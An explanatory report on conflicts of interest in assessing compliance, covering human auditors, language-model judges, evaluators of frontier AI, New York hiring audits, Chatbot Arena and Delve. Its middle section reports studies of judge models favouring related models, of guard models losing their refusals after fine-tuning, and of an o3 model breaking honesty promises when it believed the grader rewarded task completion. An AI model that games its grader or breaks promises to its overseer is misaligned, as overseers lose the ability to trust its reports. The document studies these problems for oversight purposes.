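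Inspectors who return to a factory may report fewer violations because they have become friendly with its managers, or because they look in the same places as last time. Short and colleagues think both explanations are plausible and cannot separate them. The first doesn't apply to a judge model itself, though a vendor's account manager might become friendly with the firm. The second applies more strongly to software than to inspectors, since an unchanged model has the same blind spots in every audit.

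*Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), a summary of the research, cites the result on returning inspectors as support for rotating auditors. But the effect is only about 4%, and Gujarat's three-year limit on keeping the same audit firm had not stopped false reports. Switching between judge models would help only if the models made different mistakes and the firm couldn't tune each new one.

Auditors found an estimated 0.2 more violations on unannounced visits, a difference that could be chance. This is a little surprising, because a factory with several weeks' notice can unlock its fire exits before the visit. Training made a clearer difference, but only training in inspection itself, such as how to spot a falsified payroll. The inspection company's courses taught auditors to find violations, whereas a firm that fine-tunes its own judge model may train it to do something else.

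### Shading a judgment without noticing

An auditor who invents a dust reading knows it is false, but bias can be harder to notice where the rules are vague. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process they call moral seduction. If they are right, penalties for deliberate fraud will not address much of the problem.

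Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this idea on 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor considering putting money into it. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

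The gap of 8 percentage points is notable because the instruction was weak. No client existed, no fee was at stake and nobody had to defend a decision. But when the auditors gave the figure they thought was right, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The participants were also unusually wary, since the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen after its conviction for obstructing justice.

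The experiment varied only whom the auditors believed they were serving. It gives some support to the idea that auditors are stricter when they work for investors. It does not show that they are more accurate, because the cases had no correct answers to compare with, and someone buying a company may prefer a low valuation. It also doesn't test what happens when investors themselves want a good result, as US life insurers did with private ratings.

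Two further experiments, with volunteers who were not auditors, tested whether people can set a bias aside. In one, 112 participants played the buyer or seller of a company, or an adviser to one of them. The advisers first gave a public opinion of the company's value. They then gave the experimenters a private estimate, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Their private estimates were still biased towards the side they had advised. Moore and colleagues conclude that the advisers believed their own biased opinions. The reward was small, though, and a much larger one might have reduced the bias more.

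A judge model earns no fee, so moral seduction mainly affects the people who build it. Fine-tuning often requires someone to label ambiguous cases much like the ones in the experiment. Suppose a vendor's staff label 1,000 borderline messages and favour the client by as much as those auditors did. They would mark 290 as lawful instead of 210, and the model would learn a looser standard from the 80 extra examples. An investigator who questioned the staff would find that they believed every label was correct.

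Decision Science News describes research by Cain, Moore and Loewenstein, who found that disclosing a conflict of interest can increase bias because advisers who have admitted a conflict feel freer to act on it. They studied human advisers, and the effect does not extend to software itself. It might extend to the staff who label the software's examples, if their employer has already disclosed who pays them.

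## Laboratory tests of language models used as judges

Researchers can give a language model the same case a hundred times and change one fact each time, which nobody can do with an auditor inspecting a factory. They can therefore measure how much a verdict depends on the case, and how much on the model's training or how closely the model is related to whatever it is judging.

### How closely models match legal experts

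The most direct test of compliance judgments is AIReg-Bench, the set of 120 fictional documents that Marino and colleagues built around the EU AI Act. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to invent AI systems for eight high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. For each system, the model generated a plan for whether and how the system would breach one of five articles of the Act, on matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It then wrote documentation to fit the plan. A third of the plans called for compliance. Six experts, a mix of law students, graduates and lawyers, scored the documents from 1 to 5 and generally found them plausible.

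The table shows five of the ten models tested. A positive difference means the model scored more leniently than the experts' median, and a rank correlation of 1 would mean it ranked the documents in exactly the same order as the experts.

| Model | Average difference from experts | Rank correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 0.84 |
| Grok 4 | +0.24 | 0.83 |
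| GPT-4o | +0.46 | 0.84 |
| o3 mini | +0.74 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o ordered the documents as well as GPT-5 did but scored them half a point higher. Banks' risk models also ranked well but were lenient overall. A firm could choose GPT-4o and truthfully cite its rank correlation. The most lenient model, o3 mini, scored 54% of the documents above the experts' median and only 2% below it.

The experts also disagreed with one another. One was on average 0.9 points stricter than the rest and another 0.6 points more lenient, a wider gap than the one between the strictest and most lenient models. On one credit-scoring system, two experts gave the top score and the third gave the lowest. Marino and colleagues call the agreement moderate and too low for strong conclusions. This disagreement also means that a firm could get a lenient judge by fine-tuning a model on the labels of one well-qualified but lenient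 lawyer.

The newest models in the test date from 2025, and there seems to be no published rerun on later ones. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) gives some idea of how well models apply clear legal rules. It repeats experiments first run on human judges, with the legally correct answer fixed in advance. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every decision, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92% and Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. Making one party more sympathetic had no detectable effect on any of these models.

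Another model, GPT-4.1, followed the law every time when the law was a flexible standard and never when it was a strict rule. It may have defaulted to the law of the place where both parties lived, regardless of the rule. A firm that tested GPT-4.1 on only one kind of case would have found that it followed the law either always or never.

### Judgment without a written rule

Models do much worse when experts can't point to a rule. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher strongly preferred one proposal. Other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time.

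The models' accuracy ranged from 41% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, luck alone can move a score by about 10 percentage points either way, so only the best model, Claude Fable 5, did better than chance, and only narrowly. The others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did not. More reasoning raised Claude Fable 5's accuracy from 48% to 60%.

The experts did better than the models on pairs chosen partly because experts could agree about them, so the human figure may not hold for less clear cases. Before the discussions and the selection of clear cases, researchers agreed with colleagues only 53% of the time. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also doubted that either side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

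Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, even though they were instructed not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, but this comparison covered only 18 pairs.

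Deciding whether an advert is misleading falls somewhere between these tests, so good results on the EU AI Act documents are encouraging for judging technical files, but less so for judging marketing emails.

### Judges related to what they judge

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own answers. It is hard to measure because a good model's answers may deserve high scores. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares how a judge model ranked its own answer to a medical question with how outside models ranked the same answer. In a test called Real-POCQi, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside models did.

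The effect remained after adjustments for answer order and for judges that score everything generously. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken it. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it by about 8%, the opposite of what the researchers expected, so hiding the names offers little protection.

Other researchers doubt that this is favouritism. A model that gets a hard question wrong will probably misjudge the answers too, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore proposes counting self-preference only if a judge favours its own wrong answer more than an equally bad one from a similar model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had models make selections instead of writing text, which removed differences of style. When judges were not told whose selection they were scoring, self-preference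 disappeared. Labelling a selection "self" raised its score and labelling it "other" lowered it, even when the label was false.

These results may be compatible, since medical answers carry a model's style and reasoning while bare selections do not. The dispute matters less for compliance than it seems, because a misleading advert can be cleared by mistake, without any favouritism. For example, a model that wrongly treats the length of a 0% rate as optional information may write an advert that omits it and then clear that advert.

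A judge model can also be related to a product without being the same model. Developers often train a small model on a larger model's answers, then use the larger model to judge the small one. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour student models trained on their own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students' answers against each other.

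The preference leakage score compares a student's win rate under its related judge with its win rate under the other student's judge. If two students are equally good on average, a score of 20% means that each wins 60% of contests under its own judge and 40% under the other's. With GPT-4o and Gemini, the average score was 24% for one type of student and 28% for the other. With Llama and Gemini, it was 16% and 22%. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero.

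The score fell as the relationship became more distant, in tests on one student type with GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The training method also mattered. When the large model only chose between pairs of answers for the student to learn from, the score was 5.2%. The score was slightly negative when the student saw four of the large model's answers as examples, with no training. Mixing in other data reduced the effect proportionally, and there was no threshold for the large model's share of the data below which the effect disappeared.

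The judges could not reliably recognise their own student models' answers, so asking a judge whether it has a conflict of interest would not help. A separate program trained to tell the students apart was right 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, which shows that the students had picked up traits from their teachers.

The main experiment had no human verdicts, so its scores show that judges favour related models but not which judge is right. Li and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-4 on pairs of answers that people had labelled. It wrongly preferred a related model's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other answer. Correcting its scores with a separate set of cases cut this gap to 7.3 points, but changing its instructions did not reduce it.

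These results concern judgments of which answer is better, and nobody has shown that the effects are the same size for verdicts on compliance. Leakage was weakest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger for writing, which suggests it would be stronger when a judge decides whether a statement is misleading than when it checks whether a file includes a log. AIReg-Bench allows a rough check, because an OpenAI model wrote its documents. On average, the four OpenAI judges scored the documents 0.24 points higher than the experts did, and the other six models scored them 0.08 points higher. But the four OpenAI judges ranged from 0.19 points below the experts to 0.74 points above, so the difference is very weak evidence that judges favour documents written by a model from the same family.

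The relationship becomes a problem if a firm's product and its judge are built on the same base model. Suppose the consumer lender uses a language model to draft its messages, and 30 of the 100 misleading ones result from an error that the judge also makes. The judge passes all 30, plus the usual 16% of the other 70, or about 11. With its threshold unchanged, it now passes about 41 misleading messages instead of 16.

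Adding a second judge from the same model family would not help much. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that agreement between a judge and a related model is not independent verification, and proposes looking for models that make the same errors. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that judges favor models from their own family, and even models that merely behave like them.

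### What fine-tuning does to a judge

Fine-tuning usually makes a judge better at the task it is trained on, as it did for the Chinese financial model that Dou and colleagues built. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) notes that developers often prefer tuned judges because they are less prone to some common biases and can outperform much larger models that receive only instructions.

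Tuning may improve a judge only on the task it was tuned for. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) concluded that judges tuned on a single task became "task-specific" classifiers that generalised poorly. The researchers trained three kinds of model on the same labels and got similar verdicts from all three, though one was 20 times smaller than the others. Apparently the judges had learned the labels, and the larger ones made little use of their broader abilities. Newer models may lose less of their ability to generalise, but a lender that tunes a judge on mortgage adverts should not expect it to work on a new savings product. A judge may also become outdated if the lender starts using a different model to write the adverts.

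Ordinary fine-tuning can do worse damage. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that three guard models, which screen content for harm, all deteriorated after further training on harmless data. WildGuard's refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%. Granite Guardian's fell from 85% to 0%, and it could no longer distinguish harmful content from harmless. The proposed explanation is that a specialised model stores this distinction in a few internal features, which further training can easily disturb.

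General-purpose models have a similar weakness. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes studies in which they gave more harmful answers after training on everyday instructions, and one in which they did so after training on school mathematics problems.

A vendor could therefore weaken a compliance model while teaching it an insurer's tone of voice, without using any wrong labels. This goes further than the drift in the lender's model, which came from an unbalanced choice of compliance cases. Any test with a few known violations would reveal a collapse to zero, but a smaller loss is harder to detect. If the detection rate fell from 84% to 74%, a test with 20 known violations would catch about 15 instead of 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

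### Models that learn what the grader wants

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores each attempt at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do the task well or to do whatever the grader rewards, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards good work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model was influenced more by its grader's wishes or its users' by changing what it believed each preferred. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred another. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style it associated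 with the grader, the grader's wishes were influencing it more than the users'. The method gave the right answer on models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please a known party.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, against both users and OpenAI's leadership. In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

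The late version broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents. Believing that the grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour, so its honesty seems to have depended partly on what it expected the grader to reward. The strength of the trend varied between tests. The results come from coding tasks and from models without the safety training that a released product gets, so they don't show how often a finished model behaves this way.

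The finding by Højmark and colleagues is relevant to compliance judges in two ways, although they did not study such judges. If a firm's own reviewers score a judge model's verdicts during reinforcement learning, the model may learn to give the verdicts those reviewers prefer instead of the ones the law requires. A firm could also use its judge as the grader when it trains a product, such as a customer chatbot. If the judge then found no violations by the chatbot, that would be weak evidence of how the chatbot behaves where the judge cannot observe it or makes mistakes.

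### No experiment with money at stake

None of these experiments, and apparently no other published experiment, gives the person who tunes the judge a financial stake in lenient verdicts. Nobody intended the judges in Li and colleagues' study to favour related models, or the guard models to lose their standards. The tests show that training can greatly change a judge's verdicts, but not how much people would change them if they were paid to. The evidence on that still comes from rating agencies, banks and human auditors.

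Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give several teams the same base model and labelled adverts. They could pay half the teams for accuracy and the other half for the number of adverts their judge clears, then test every judge on adverts no team had seen.

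## How AI systems and compliance claims are assessed today

Assessors of AI already face pressures that the laboratory tests left out. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models choose which outsiders may examine them, and New York employers choose who audits their hiring software. The public record shows many ways such verdicts could become too favourable, but seldom how large the bias was.

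### Who picks the evaluators of frontier models

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the start of 2026, most outside assessments of frontier AI used only public information and publicly available products. Evaluators who wanted more access needed the developer's permission, which usually came through a one-off contract whose terms outsiders rarely saw. The developer could substantially influence when the assessment took place, what it covered and whether the results were published. Readers of published results therefore often couldn't tell under what conditions the test had run, or whether negative findings had been softened or withheld.

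Brundage and colleagues say that outsiders have no way to know whether softening is common, and they don't claim that it is. They also propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. Only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. The best current practice reaches the first level, and the top two aren't yet feasible. So even an evaluator with no conflict of interest has to trust much of what the company it is assessing says.

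Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess frontier models and would benefit from more demand for audits. Those contributors also know these contracts first-hand. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body set up by the large developers, gives a similar account, in which a company's internal teams assess a model's dangerous capabilities and then its safeguards. Outsiders can confirm or supplement that work "where appropriate". Where no law requires an outside assessment, the developer decides when one is appropriate.

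Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* notes that charities have helped to pay for independent assessments, but calls this money unpredictable and insufficient. Charitable funding makes the arrangement less like credit rating, where the issuer being rated usually pays. An evaluator funded by a charity doesn't need the developer's fee, but it still needs the developer's permission for each assessment.

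The earlier rule for software vendors compares a client's share of the business with the chance of exposure. It also applies to evaluators, with access in place of profit. Suppose an evaluator works with four equally important developers. If one of them demands a gentler report, the evaluator is better off refusing only if the chance of exposure is at least 25%. Evaluators who care about AI safety for its own sake will refuse more often than this rule predicts. But there are very few frontier developers, so each one has a lot of leverage.

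In September 2026 the leaders of several developers called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and committed to giving them access like an employee's to training, testing and deployment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the promise but warns that it could mean little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the promised access yields useful results, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

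The first large test of the promise came on 16 November, when OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners and acting voluntarily, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September. OpenAI presented them as meeting a different and weaker commitment, the White House accord. The agreements could be a retreat or a first step, and Mowshowitz hopes they are a first step.

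All this gives developers control over who assesses them and what the assessors see. None of these accounts includes anything like Gujarat's back-checks, so it is unknown whether the resulting reports are too favourable.

### The independence standard and its critic

Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. It is about 19 pages long and ends with a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with their reports.

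Its two most relevant conditions require that the company under assessment have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the assessment. One checklist item is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Another covers ownership stakes, including any that a competitor holds in the evaluator.

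The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September with more than 100 signatures, sets out conditions for evaluators working inside frontier AI developers. The developer should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on what the evaluator finds. The evaluator should keep full editorial control. The letter also asks developers to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree.

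These conditions still allow the developer to pay a flat fee. Banning payment that depends on the findings would have ruled out the arrangement in Bolton and colleagues' model of rating agencies, but it would not have helped with New York State's car emissions tests, where stations charged a fixed price and competition still made them more lenient.

The most detailed criticism, Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces the money and careers behind the Forum's members. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that fund the evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of Guidelight, a Forum member, advised OpenAI on policy and later ran a philanthropic fund's AI programme. If Bak-Coleman is right, charitable money, an alternative to developers' fees, is less independent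 than it looks. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors had funded the groups that assess those companies.

His evidence consists of connections, and he doesn't claim that any evaluator changed a verdict. He says his concern is the structure and how it looks to the public, and he applies a test from METR's own policy: would a reasonable outsider who knew all the details have materially less trust in the assessment? The direction of any bias isn't obvious. Many of these charities give money because they fear that AI could be catastrophic, and a funder with that fear might prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one.

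People involved in the Forum contacted Bak-Coleman after the post appeared and pointed him to AEF-1, the only reply he reports. This led to a second, more specific attack. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 3 December, looks for gaps in the standard and gives real examples of several.

| Gap he alleges | His example | What is established |
|---|---|---|
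| The checklist asks about simultaneous employment but not about job talks | A METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing it | He links to the disclosures section of METR's own report. Nothing shows that the talks affected the findings |
| It doesn't ask about recent employment | A former OpenAI employee is credited on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI | The move is public, but he says the report's checklist omits it |
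| It doesn't ask about past consulting | A former OpenAI consultant co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o | The consultant's own website mentions the work |
| A competitor may control the evaluator | Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI | Both facts are public. Whether Anthropic still has the stake, or any control, is not |

Other fields routinely close these gaps. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Two American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion of a recommendation but not vote on it. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 ignores this experience, and that most of its 39 references are to work on AI.

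The criticism is fair to the checklist but a little less fair to the standard as a whole, because AEF-1 also imposes a general duty on evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts. A conscientious evaluator would presumably report a pending job offer under that duty, as METR seems to have done. But a checklist is meant for evaluators who are less conscientious, or who sincerely believe that a conflict hasn't affected them. The Goodfire case is also an odd example of leniency, since an investor in OpenAI's rival would, if anything, prefer a harsh report on OpenAI.

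Bak-Coleman also argues that an evaluator may soften a report in the hope of being invited to do the next one. AEF-1 has no remedy for this, and more disclosure wouldn't help much, because every evaluator that needs a developer's permission for access has the same conflict.

### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check that the controls work, and "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess them. A board committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and see that problems get fixed. The accord creates no legal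 duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

There were no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

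Companies must hire their auditors by the end of December, but have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for the controls those auditors will assess. Each company therefore picks its auditor and has a large say in the standard. If the auditor checks only whether the company meets its own minimum, a company with a low minimum can get a clean report even from an honest auditor.

Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article, that the accord calls for independence without defining it. She objects that it doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different levels of rigour. An assessment firm might help design a company's controls and then be hired to judge them. Or it might agree to a narrow scope, find nothing wrong within it, and leave customers thinking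 the whole system was safe.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of this kind, as Fortune discloses. Her remedies include minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Both would favour firms like hers over small research groups, which is a reason to be careful with them. Her factual claim is easier to check, and Mascellino's summary of the text contains no definition of independence either.

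The accord therefore leaves room for both rating shopping and catering. It has produced no verdicts yet, so neither can be measured. Its vague terms will matter more if outside audits become compulsory, as California and dozens of countries want, according to Johnson (2026) in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City already requires an audit for one use of AI, and its record is not encouraging. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers that use software to score or rank job candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must post a summary online. The auditor must not have helped build or run the software, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

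The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply.

Few employers posted audits or the notices that the law requires them to give candidates. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched for these documents from 391 employers. They found 13 notices and 18 audits, so an audit was visible for fewer than 5% of the employers.

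The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might be ignoring it. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell these cases apart.

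The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department in charge had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, operators misdirected three-quarters of their calls about hiring software.

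The comptroller's review served as a back-check, and its result resembles Gujarat's. But the first assessor here was a public agency with no client to please. If the 17 cases were real violations, the agency was lenient because it lacked effort or expertise. Moving assessment out of the firm's control does not help if the new assessor barely investigates.

Private auditors in New York have a reason to be lenient, since an employer that dislikes one auditor's numbers can hire another next year. Because the audits have no pass mark, a lenient auditor would favour the employer through choices about data. The city's rules sometimes let an employer rely on an audit that pools data from several employers. Suppose two employers of equal size use the same software, and both select 40% of men. One selects 24% of women, a ratio of 0.6, and the other selects 40%, a ratio of 1. The pooled ratio is 0.8,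 which the first employer can post instead of its own 0.6.

Employers can also choose not to publish an audit. In interviews for *Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves and colleagues, auditors described clients who had paid for an audit and then withheld it. This is the selective publication found in models of rating shopping, except that an employer needs only one auditor because it can leave a bad result unpublished. Researchers have measured how rarely employers publish audits, but nobody seems to have measured whether the published ones are too favourable, which would require a second auditor with access to the same hiring data.

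### Chatbot Arena

Outsiders have come closest to measuring score inflation on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues, documents how a few developers could publish only the best of many private scores. A developer's gain from this depends on the size of the random errors in those scores.

The researchers tested this by submitting two identical copies of a small model under different names. The copies scored 17 points apart, enough to change places with several competitors. The researchers also found that the site had shared far more of its users' questions with some developers than with others. Developers can train on those questions, which improves their models on the kind of question Chatbot Arena gets but not necessarily on anything else. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models the site ranks,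 so the critics have a stake in the ranking too.

The operators said the rules were fair because any developer could submit as many versions as it liked. They disputed some of the paper's figures and said it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models that nobody else could try. They also rejected the simulation behind the estimate of score inflation, arguing that a developer that tests several versions and releases the top scorer may simply have found its best model.

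The last argument is partly right. New votes shrink the effect of luck on a version's score but preserve real differences between versions. If luck adds 20 points to the winning version's private score, only 2 of those points remain once the votes cast after release outnumber the private ones by nine to one, but by then the developer has already had the publicity from its launch.

A larger problem than luck is that a developer can submit a different version of a model for ranking from the one it releases. In April 2025, an "experimental" version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place on the ranking site LMArena. Meta had disclosed the tuning in its announcement, though not prominently. When LMArena tested the publicly downloadable version, it came 32nd. The site's operators said that Meta had misread their policy, and they changed it.

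Both scores may have been accurate, since users evidently liked the chattier model. The scores differed because Meta chose which version Chatbot Arena tested, and it submitted a different one from the version most people would get. A lender could do the same with a customer chatbot, sending the assessor a cautious version and deploying a more persuasive one. Assessors can prevent this by obtaining the product independently, which is why Stiftung Warentest buys its test products in shops.

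The operators weren't obviously catering to Meta, and ordinary users cast the votes. It may become harder to tell whether the operators are catering to developers, because they have since turned the project into a company that sells evaluation services to AI developers, including ones it ranks.

### Delve

The last case is software that helps companies prove their compliance. Before buying from a software company, business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accountant gives an opinion on how the company protects data. Desai describes a new offering that pairs a SOC 2 report with a certificate for AI agents and repeats the technical tests every quarter.

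A SOC 2 examination used to take months, largely because staff had to collect evidence such as access records and security policies. Delve, a start-up that raised $32 million in 2025, sells software that does much of this work. The company can also introduce clients to audit firms in its network.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver, who claimed to have worked for a former client, accused Delve of selling "fake compliance". According to TechCrunch, the writer alleged that Delve invented evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions, and that the audit firms then signed with little or no checking. The writer relied on a leaked spreadsheet with links to clients' draft reports. According to the writer, drafts for different clients had nearly the same wording, and some already contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the client had supplied the facts they were supposed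 to be based on.

Delve denied this, saying that it only organises information and gives auditors access to it, and that only independent, licensed auditors issue the reports. It said clients can bring their own auditor or choose one from its network. It described the documents as draft templates, which other compliance companies also provide, and said these were not pre-filled evidence.

The similar wording is weak evidence, because SOC 2 reports contain much standard text and reports from two honest auditors can look alike. A conclusion drafted before the evidence arrived would be far more serious, since an auditor is supposed to form that opinion personally. Even then, the auditor might have tested everything and found the draft correct, or signed it unread. The auditor's dated working papers would help to show which happened.

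Some of Delve's partners acted before the allegations against it were resolved. LiteLLM, an AI software company that had used Delve, said it would redo its certification with a competitor and choose its own auditor. In April 2026 the start-up investor Y Combinator, an early backer, parted ways with Delve. These were business decisions by organisations protecting their own reputations, not findings by a court or the accounting profession, and they don't establish that the allegations are true.

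If the allegations are true, Delve controlled the auditors' inputs and much of their output. The audit firms would also have had a strong reason to cater to Delve. By the same rule as for the evaluator with four developers, an audit firm that gets 80% of its work through one software company's referrals does better to agree to a false pass unless the chance of exposure is at least 80%. That incentive exists wherever the company that prepares the evidence also refers clients to the auditor, even if Delve did nothing wrong.

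The leak doesn't show how many clients got a report they didn't deserve. Some may have had excellent security and a badly produced report. To measure false passes, an auditor with no ties to Delve would have to re-examine a random sample of its certified clients.

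## Options that change who selects and pays the assessor

Most of the assessors described so far work for companies that chose them and usually pay them. Some proposals would let companies choose only licensed assessors, or would have a central body choose instead. Others would give insurers, public officials or users a larger part in the assessment. Most of these proposals concern frontier AI developers, but a financial regulator could use the same arrangements for the consumer lender and its judge model.

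### Licensed verifiers that the developer chooses

In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete for their business. Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than officials do and can update technical standards faster than legislatures can amend laws.

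The most detailed bill of this kind is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require the largest developers to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that assesses whether their safety practices are adequate. A wider group of developers would hire an auditor each year to check only that they follow their own published safety framework. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) describes a smaller, voluntary pilot that the state has already enacted, which runs from July 2027 to June 2030.

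| | FRONTIER Act, July text: IVOs | FRONTIER Act, July text: compliance auditors | Connecticut pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Nobody has to take part |
| Selection | The developer retains a licensed IVO | The developer retains a competent third party | The company goes to one of up to five approved bodies |
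| Payment | No explicit rule | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | No explicit rule |
| Conflicts of interest | The IVO must show independence from the AI industry; regulations will set the details | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Applicants submit their own policies for avoiding conflicts |
| Loss of licence | Compulsory on certain findings | No licence needed | The state may suspend or revoke approval |

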